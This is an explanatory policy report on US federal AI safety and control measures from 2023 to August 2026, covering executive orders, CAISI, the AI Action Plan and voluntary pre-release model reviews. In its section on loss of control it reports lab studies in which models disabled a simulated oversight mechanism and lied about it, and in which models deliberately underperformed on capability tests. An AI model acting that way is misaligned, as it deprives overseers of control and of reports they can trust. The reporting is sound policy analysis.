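# US federal policy on AI control and safety under the second Trump administration

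## What is frontier AI risk, and how did Washington handle it before 2025?

US federal policy on AI control and safety consists of the orders, statutes, standards, testing programmes and agreements that the government uses to try to limit the harm the most capable AI systems could cause. Most of it dates from 2023 or later. President Joe Biden's administration first obtained promises from the leading companies, then issued an executive order. President Donald Trump revoked that order when he returned to office in January 2025. He took a largely hands-off approach until June 2026, when he ordered voluntary government reviews of some models before release. In September 2026, he and six AI companies signed an accord on the companies' responsibilities.

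Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text, produce software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas older AI systems each did a single job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses "frontier" for AI that matches or exceeds today's most advanced systems, so a frontier model of 2023 no longer counts as one. Lawmakers need a more fixed definition, and each law or order sets its own, based on the computing power used in training, comparison with named models, or a test score. Computing power is probably the easiest of these to check, but it is an indirect measure of what a model can do. The report notes that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra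 computing power when a model is used. A count of training operations does not include the computing power used after training, when the model is running.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Misuse means that a person uses a model for a harmful purpose. Policy has focused on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, where a model might give a few people abilities that used to require a trained team.

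The evidence on cyberattacks comes from real events. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that new models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent. It also cites Anthropic's account of a set of largely automated attacks in 2025 in which the attackers used Anthropic's own model. Defenders can use the same ability to find and patch flaws first, and it is still uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more.

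The evidence on weapons is more indirect because nobody can run the decisive experiment. Researchers instead run uplift studies, which compare how people do on a related task with and without a model's help. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It is still unclear how much material obstacles hinder those novices. By July 2026 Casper and Mindermann were warning that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years", partly because they expected similarly capable models to appear soon with open weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who can download them can strip out the safeguards.

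AI models can cause harm by accident when they invent facts, write faulty code or give bad advice. The risk is greater with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight, because the damage may happen before anyone can step in.

Loss of control occurs when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues focus on severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and name three conditions for them. The system must have the necessary capabilities, such as hiding its behaviour from monitors and carrying out long plans. It must also tend to use those capabilities against people's intentions, either because someone instructed it to or because training gave it goals its developer did not intend. Finally, people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. Policy can act most directly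 on this last condition. For example, a customer-service chatbot without access to cloud computing cannot copy itself to new servers, however it was trained.

Laboratory studies have produced partial examples of the first two. When researchers gave models a goal to pursue "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In other experiments, models scored lower on capability tests after researchers told them a high score would restrict their deployment.

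Experts disagree about where this leads. Some consider outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the needed capabilities or that monitoring will detect the problem in time. The dispute is mostly about future systems, and evidence on present ones goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues, using research published before December 2025, concluded that the systems of that time could not cause a loss of control. In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann described behaviour that undermines control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. Models had begun to recognise when they were being tested, and developers were relying more on AI systems to oversee other AI systems.

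*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on incident records up to August 2026, lists misuse and crime among the risks that already show up strongly in actual incidents. Concern about loss of control rests much more on experiments and theory. This difference partly explains why governments have usually addressed hacking and weapons first.

### How control differs from safety

AI safety is the broader idea. Bengio and colleagues define a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious use or malfunction. Almost any precaution can count as a safety measure, including filtering training data, refusing dangerous requests and testing before release.

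AI control covers the technical and organisational measures that keep a system within set limits even if it behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Casper and Mindermann treat it as one of four areas of safety research, alongside risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, and society's resilience to failures. They distinguish it from alignment, which means making a system behave as intended. Control is for when alignment has failed or nobody can be sure it succeeded. Typical measures are confining an agent to a closed computing environment, limiting its permissions, monitoring its written reasoning and actions, and maintaining a working way to stop it.

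A measure can reduce misuse without improving control, or the reverse. A model that refuses to help design a pathogen is safer, but its refusal does nothing to contain it. A monitor that suspends an agent for trying to copy its own weights is a control measure, but it would do little to stop a customer from getting help with a phishing email. A government can therefore run a serious programme on misuse and still do very little about control.

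### What the federal government can use

The federal government needs a statute, a law passed by Congress, to bind a company against its will. A statute can create duties, agencies and penalties, but Congress moves slowly, and by January 2025 it had passed no law on the safety of frontier models. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 gave federal law its general definition of AI, which appears in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, but put no safety duties on developers. Older criminal statutes apply to people who misuse AI. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine point to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the laws on wire fraud and identity fraud. Prosecutors can use these laws against an intruder after an intrusion, but the laws do not require the developer of the intruder's AI model to test or guard it.

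Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency, which can then write rules with the force of law, within the limits of its statute. The agency usually has to publish a draft and answer public comments, which can take a year or more, and companies can challenge the final rule in court. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer defer to an agency's own reading of an ambiguous statute, which makes it riskier for an agency to rely on an old law to regulate a new technology.

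An executive order is much faster than legislation because the president can issue one without a vote, but the next president can cancel it in a day. It binds federal agencies, and it can create new duties for companies only where a statute already gives the government that power. Under standard clauses, agencies must stay within existing law and the money Congress has provided, and nobody gains a right to enforce the order in court. Biden's 2023 order also left out independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which he could only encourage to act.

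Technical standards describe good practice, for instance in testing a model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes such guidance for AI, including its AI Risk Management Framework. Companies may ignore it unless a statute, rule or contract makes it compulsory. In 2023, Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to build the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and told White House officials to then coordinate agencies in making suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory.

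As a customer, the government can write safety conditions into its contracts, but a company that dislikes them can turn down the sale and offer the same model to everyone else. Export controls are compulsory, and the Commerce Department can use them to restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Since October 2022 it has used them to keep the most advanced AI chips from China. Export controls determine who outside the country gets a technology, but they have little effect on how carefully an American company tests or contains a model at home, and they cannot recall weights that a developer has already published.

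The Biden administration began with voluntary agreements. These need no legal authority, so a government can reach one within weeks and include subjects that no statute covers. However, companies agree only to terms they can accept.

### The promises of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight pledges, three of which matter most for frontier risk. The companies pledged to have people inside and outside the firm try to make new models misbehave before major releases (red-teaming), to share information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments, and to protect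 unreleased model weights from theft. The other five pledges covered outside reporting of flaws, labels for AI-generated sound and images, public reports on each model's limits, research on harms such as bias, and the use of AI for problems such as cancer.

The red-teaming pledge already covered more than misuse. Besides weapons and cyber capabilities, testers were to examine whether a model could control physical systems and whether it could copy itself.

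However, the July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released (its examples of released models included GPT-4 and Claude 2), so it covered nothing then on the market. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compared new models with each company's own most advanced model. This was stricter for companies behind the leaders, because it could cover a company's best model yet even if that model trailed GPT-4.

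None of this legally bound the companies. The Associated Press, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The administration called the commitments only a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect.

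### Executive Order 14110

Biden moved to binding requirements on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. Most of the order gave work to federal agencies, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classes it as applying primarily to government. But in Section 4.2, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to direct the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023).

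Biden's order defined that term as a broadly trained, widely applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, chiefly its weights). The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control or oversight through deception. A federal definition therefore included loss of control alongside weapons and hacking as early as 2023. A model met the definition even if it was released with safeguards.

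Nobody can read such properties off a model that is still in training, so the order supplied provisional numbers until the Commerce Department set its own:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second

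At full theoretical speed, a cluster at that limit would need a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

Developers above the threshold had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests. NIST was to write guidance for those tests, and until it did, companies had to report the results of any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of models to influence events, and self-replication. Owners of large computing clusters had to disclose the clusters' location and computing power.

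This was a duty to disclose. A company needed no permission to train or release a model, and a bad test result did not oblige it to hold the model back. Until NIST issued its guidance, a company that had not tested for these dangers had no results to report. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when Biden left office in January 2025. A companion measure, also still a proposal at that point, would have required American cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. It rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

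### The AI Safety Institute

After the order, the administration established the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines for advanced AI. The institute had no power to demand access to models, so it negotiated separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it announced on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum would give the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and each company would also research how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

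Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. They nevertheless let federal testers examine a model themselves before its public release, which the reporting duty did not. When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the reporting duty lost its basis. The revocation did not formally change the memoranda or the 2023 promises, because they had never drawn legal force from the order.

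## What did the administration change in 2025?

In 2025 the Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI, made American dominance in AI its stated policy, renamed the federal testing institute and published a plan with about a hundred recommendations. The January orders were legally binding on federal agencies but put no new duties on AI developers.

### The repeal of 20 January

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memoranda from the Biden years. In the opening section he attacked diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules, but he gave no reason specific to AI.

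The repeal ended the order's instructions to agencies, and with them developers' duty to report on their largest models. Actions agencies had already taken under the order, such as issuing guidance and setting up the AI Safety Institute, stayed in effect until changed. Trump told the heads of his domestic and economic policy councils to review these actions and rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. He also gave his national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to cancel.

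The repeal of Biden's order left intact at least part of the legal basis for the proposed reporting rule on cloud providers. That basis includes the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the president can use only during a declared national emergency. Biden's order had amended a 2015 order that declared such an emergency over malicious cyber activity, and Trump told Congress in March 2025 that the emergency remained in effect.

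### Executive Order 14179

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its only stated policy is "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. In the opening Trump wrote that the order revokes certain AI policies, but the operative sections set up a review and don't revoke anything.

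Trump's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order. They were to identify any measures that conflicted with the new policy of AI dominance or might obstruct it. The agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures, or propose to do so, within existing law. Where a change took time, they had to grant every exemption the rules allowed in the meantime. The review had to start immediately, but Trump set no deadline for finishing it and did not require anyone to publish the results.

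Two other tasks did have deadlines. The same three officials had 180 days to write an action plan, and the White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's use and purchase of AI.

Under the review, officials judged Biden-era work by whether it supported US dominance in AI, with no separate criterion for danger. The word "risk" does not appear in the order, and "safe" appears only where it cites the title of Biden's order. Officials could still keep model testing if they believed it helped the United States stay ahead, and the AI Safety Institute outlasted the review's first months.

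### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments and technology companies. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He promised that American AI would remain the world's gold standard, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, rejected ideological bias in AI, and pledged a growth policy that favoured workers. He said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" and called for power plants and chip factories instead.

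The speech had no legal effect, but Vance announced that the coming action plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". The United States also did not join the more than 60 nations that signed the summit's joint statement (Associated Press, 2025).

Vance was less dismissive of safety than that line suggests. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an approving commentary, quotes him saying he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to stop adversaries from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people". The dangers he took seriously came mainly from hostile governments, and he did not discuss what an American model might do without anyone's direction.

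The institute's staff were not invited to Paris, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). A week after the speech, the administration was preparing to dismiss many of them in a government-wide firing of probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires. The institute was so new that nearly all its staff were recent hires, and Axios could not establish whether officials objected to the work or had picked the people who were easiest to fire. The plan seemed inconsistent with the views of the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. The institute narrowly escaped major cuts, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

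### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. NIST had set up the institute at Biden's direction and no statute established it, so Lutnick could change it without a vote in Congress. The decision to drop "safety" from the name may have come late, because five days earlier Axios had reported a new name that kept the word. Some members of Congress had also wanted a change. In February Representative Jay Obernolte planned to reintroduce a bill to call the body the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

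Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, set out the old mission in May 2024 in the Commerce Department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The new mission is in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The table compares the two.

| | AI Safety Institute, May 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Understand and reduce the risks of AI in order to gain its benefits | Evaluate and enhance American AI while keeping it secure |
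| Testing | Advanced models, for "potential and emerging risks" | Capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| Guidance | How to evaluate models and reduce their risks | How to measure and improve security; help with voluntary industry standards |
| Research | The science of AI safety | Joint work with industry on using and securing commercial AI |
| Foreign models | No stated task | Assess adversaries' systems, including for backdoors |
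| Work abroad | Build a network of safety institutes with allies | Resist foreign regulation of American technology; ensure US dominance of standards |
| Main partners | Industry, civil society, foreign institutes | Industry, and the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Power to compel developers | None | None |

CAISI stayed inside NIST, and it still tests models, writes guidance and relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Lutnick's statement did not cancel the 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new mission omits the safety advice that the old institute had planned to give the two companies, though joint research on securing models could include such advice.

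As part of its new work on foreign models, CAISI was to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI. A backdoor is a hidden function that lets somebody make a system misbehave later. The international task changed the most. Raimondo had wanted to develop common safety science with allies, while Lutnick wanted a representative who would protect American companies from those allies' rules.

The word "demonstrable" matters most for AI control. Lutnick gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of demonstrable risks, and "such as" leaves room for others. But the evidence on loss of control comes largely from laboratory experiments, and officials could disagree about whether an experiment demonstrates a risk or only suggests one. The old wording required only a potential risk. The new wording allows CAISI to study loss of control but gives it little reason to make that a priority.

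Lutnick's comments left room for different readings of the change. He complained that others had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, and then said CAISI would hold AI to national security standards. Carvao (2025) called this "somewhat contradictory" and saw a move from safety to secure innovation. MacKenzie, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. MacKenzie's reading fits the testing work well but the international role poorly.

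### What the AI Action Plan contains

On 23 July 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, David Sacks, his adviser on AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and acting national security adviser, signed it. The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (McDermott Will & Schulte, 2025) describes the plan's goals as nonbinding. Agencies still needed legal authority and money to act on them.

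Trump signed three executive orders on the same day, and these did have legal force. One, on data centre permits, also revoked Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is mostly about building and selling AI faster, but its introduction also says the government must prevent misuse and theft and "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". A very similar phrase had disappeared from the testing centre's mission seven weeks earlier.

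The full text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA addresses control most directly in a short section on research. The section opens with the admission that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and its use in defence risky. The White House therefore recommended a research programme on interpretability (the study of why a model does what it does), AI control systems, and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, was to lead it. The plan also proposes a "hackathon" in which academics would probe AI systems for weaknesses.

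The plan does not define "AI control systems". The phrase could mean ways to contain a model that works against its operators, or just ways to make a model dependable enough for military use. The stated reason for the research is better use of AI in "high-stakes national security domains", which suggests the second meaning. Research on either would probably help with the other, since both require people to know what a model is doing.

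Outside experts disagreed about this section. Americans for Responsible Innovation described it as a call for major investment, although the plan doesn't specify an amount. The Federation of American Scientists called the wider research agenda ambitious and far-reaching. But a paper from the conservative think tank AEI, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), lists interpretability and model behaviour among the plan's "high-stakes gaps", where the government might need to be more active. The plan does address interpretability, so this criticism makes sense only as a complaint that research alone is not enough.

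On national security, the White House wanted CAISI to work with developers to test frontier models for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It reasoned that American models are ahead, so their risks are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. CAISI was also to examine adversaries' models for backdoors and other malicious behaviour. A separate section on evaluation includes guidelines to help agencies test AI for their own purposes and a suggestion that regulators might, over time, use such tests when they apply existing law.

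The biosecurity section comes closest to imposing requirements. Laboratories order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, which can check both the sequence and the customer before filling an order. The White House recommended that every institution with federal research funding use only suppliers that do this screening, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". This would have given the government leverage over laboratories, through their funding, but not over AI developers. No government-wide replacement with such enforcement had appeared by 27 August 2026, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

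The White House proposed extending existing cyber incident response, the steps organisations take after a system fails or an attacker gets in, to cover AI. Response teams would get standards and portable equipment suited to AI failures, and federal security chiefs would have to consult AI officials, including those at CAISI. A new centre under the Department of Homeland Security would circulate warnings about threats to AI systems. The recommendations would not require developers to tell the government when one of their own models has behaved dangerously.

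The table shows which agencies the main safety proposals name.

| Proposal | Agencies named |
|---|---|
| Research on interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation |
| Priority for these subjects in the next national research plan | None in this item; elsewhere the White House science office leads the research plan |
| Hackathon | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, CAISI, National Science Foundation |
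| Tests of frontier models for weapons and cyber risks | CAISI, with other expert agencies |
| Tests of adversaries' models | CAISI, with national security agencies |
| DNA screening as a condition of research funding | None |
| Data-sharing among DNA suppliers about suspicious customers | White House science office |
| Standards and equipment for AI incident response | NIST, including CAISI |
| AI in federal incident playbooks | None directly; the playbooks belong to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
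| Centre for sharing AI threat information | Homeland Security, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director |

None of these proposals came with money or a completion date. The closest the plan's safety content comes to a deadline is a recommendation that CAISI hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year. The lack of funding and dates matters especially for CAISI, which appears in 17 of the plan's recommendations and whose staff had faced dismissal only months earlier. The Wilson Center audited all 103 recommendations, which cover infrastructure and exports as well as safety, and counted seven as completed and 54 as partly carried out by late August 2026.

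Some of the plan's other policies make misuse harder to prevent. The White House encouraged developers to publish model weights but left the decision "fundamentally up to the developer". It acknowledged the value of open models for startups, research and American influence, but did not require a safety test before release. It also recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds, and Trump took this approach further in a December 2025 order against state AI laws.

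### The reasons and the replies

The administration justified its changes mainly by pointing to competition, above all with China. America's AI Action Plan opens with a "race to achieve global dominance" and argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. That could justify fewer rules if the rules slowed American developers substantially. It is a weaker argument against government testing, which can also show officials what a rival's next model might be able to do.

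When staff at the AI Safety Institute were under threat, former Commerce officials warned against losing their expertise. One told Axios that losing sight of the most powerful models might do little harm in the short term but would be dangerous later. Jim Secreto, who had been Raimondo's deputy chief of staff, argued that Trump and Lutnick would need skilled technical staff even if they wanted a different policy. The White House came close to accepting this argument in July, when it recommended testing frontier models and recruiting leading AI researchers.

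The second argument was about regulatory burden. Vance suspected large companies of asking for safety rules that would keep out smaller competitors, and told governments to ask whom such rules would benefit. The question is fair, since a large company can spread the cost of compliance over far more revenue. But it is a weak argument against Biden's reporting duty, because the threshold was so high that the duty fell mainly on very well-funded developers and spared nearly all the small ones. According to the plan, Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", so the objection was largely to rules that might have followed. Neither the January orders nor the plan contains an estimate of what the reporting had cost.

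The administration also objected to ideological content in AI. Vance cited an image generator that had depicted George Washington as black. In the plan, the White House recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, and that the government buy language models only from developers who keep them "objective". Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the purchasing rule, together with the funding limits on states, could deepen partisan divisions over AI. The objection to ideological content cannot explain the whole repeal, because Trump could have cancelled the parts of Biden's order that dealt with social harms and kept the reports on weapons, hacking and evasion of human control.

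### Safety recast as national security

Judging by 2025, the claim that the administration dropped AI safety is true of legal duties, because nothing mandatory replaced the reports that Biden had required from developers. The claim is also largely true of social harms such as bias and misinformation, which officials dropped from federal AI policy except where they saw political bias in the models themselves.

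The administration kept federal AI testing and research but changed their focus. CAISI kept the AI Safety Institute's central work and gained new tasks, and the plan treated weapons and cyberattacks as serious near-term dangers. Britain made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, as Fortune reported, ended its work on social issues such as bias.

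Trump's plan includes research that could help people keep control of AI, but its list of national security risks leaves out the possibility that a model might escape that control, which Biden's order named as a danger. Security policy focuses first on adversaries, either people who misuse a model or governments that have built a hostile one. An American model that acts against its developer's wishes involves no adversary, and in 2025 the government had no clear plan for dealing with such a model.

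Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, judged that the plan's focus on security "seems prescient" after large advances in models' cyber and autonomous capabilities. They also found that by July 2026 the White House had departed from the plan in how it dealt with the vulnerabilities those models exposed.

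## How does the government review models before release?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. The model could do this without human guidance, even against major operating systems. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations, which used it to find and patch flaws in their own software. The announcement alarmed federal officials and led the White House to back some safety measures after all, according to the NPR report *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (Michigan Public, 2026).

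Mythos probably changed minds because it fit the administration's existing view of AI risk. CAISI's 2025 mission was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and a model that can break into widely used software demonstrates a risk more plainly than a laboratory study of deception. The potential targets included banks, hospitals and the government's own networks. The warning also came from a developer that was holding back its own product. But developers gain commercially when their models sound powerful, as Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios for *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*. He thought this was another reason for the government to be able to test the models itself.

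When Anthropic planned to give another 70 organisations access to Mythos, the White House objected on national security grounds and questioned whether the company had enough computing power to serve them all. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which handles cyber policy in the White House, held two meetings with industry about such models. The office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that other officials preferred a system in which the government would see new models first but could not block their release. The order Trump eventually signed is much closer to this second idea.

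### The cancelled signing in May

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May with technology executives present, but he called it off a few hours beforehand. Since the previous evening he had spoken with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks had stepped down as the president's AI and crypto adviser in March but still advised him informally. One of Axios' sources said that Trump "just hates regulation". Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

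The industry was divided. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting. They were two of the developers most likely to face a review. One industry source raised practical doubts, asking why the Treasury Department would lead work on software vulnerabilities when other agencies had more experience of it. The same source said it was unclear whether companies could still share a model with allied governments for testing while US officials were reviewing it.

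The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access to a model. Accounts differ on whether companies would have had to provide it. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* says the proposal "would have required" them to, whereas Axios and Fortune described the programme as voluntary at the time of the cancellation. Axios and Fortune are more likely to be right, because their reports came out while the draft was under discussion and agree with each other.

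Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, after senior aides persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely. Little of substance had changed except the period, which was cut from 90 days to 30. Sacks had secured the shorter period and an agreement to limit the order to advanced models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). He also kept the framework voluntary, though some negotiators wanted it to be mandatory. He and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for a clause against compulsory licensing.

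### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has separate sections on defending computer systems and on frontier models. The frontier model section gave three officials 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, and the Secretary of Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

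Officials first had to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Biden's reporting requirement was based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and some foreign laws also use compute thresholds. A capability test can identify a dangerous model that was trained with little compute, but developers cannot work out their score on a secret test as they can work out a training total from their own records. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

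The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Department of War, none of whom has a veto. It is slightly unclear whether "such a determination" means setting the general threshold or deciding that a particular model has crossed it, but the NSA director decides either way. The order gives CAISI no role, although the three secretaries had to consult its parent agency, NIST.

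The three secretaries also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and protecting trade secrets. The developer and the government can then jointly choose "trusted partners" to get the model early. Early access is officially intended to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A bank or water utility that can use a powerful model before criminals have a similar one has time to find and fix its own weak points. Another part of the order directed CISA to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

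The order sets no standard that a model must meet before release. It also does not specify what officials should do if they find a serious danger, or whether they keep access after the 30 days.

A separate provision gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with willing companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse would coordinate scans for vulnerabilities so that participants did not duplicate or disrupt each other's work. It would also confirm that reported flaws were real, decide which were most urgent and help distribute patches. This could matter a great deal once models find flaws faster than people can fix them. In the summer the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate AI-powered cyber defence, according to The Next Web. Its work closely resembles the clearinghouse's. The order included no new money for these provisions,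 but directed the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities.

Under the clause that Sacks and Baasch wanted, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The legal journal Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement in this order anyway, because he did not invoke a statute that would allow it. The clause prevents agencies from citing this section as authority for a licensing scheme, but it does not remove their powers under other laws, which the order's closing provisions expressly preserve. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic.

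### When the 30 days end

Under the order, the review lasts up to 30 days before the date on which the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", which can be well before the public launch. The word "other" suggests that whoever drafted the order thought of the government as the first trusted partner. Many news reports, including NPR's on the day of the signing and Axios's guide to the order's deadlines, instead describe the review as lasting up to 30 days before the model's public release.

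If a developer plans to give a model to its trusted partners on 1 October, government access would begin on 1 September at the earliest. If the partners then had the model for a month before its public release, the public would get it at the start of November, about 60 days after officials first did. The order sets no limit on the partner stage, so the government could have a model for much longer than a month before the public does. Because the order says "up to" 30 days, a developer that offered only three would still be within the wording. The order also does not specify how to count the days if a developer skips the partner stage and releases a model directly to the public.

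### The framework of August 2026

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline, but the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

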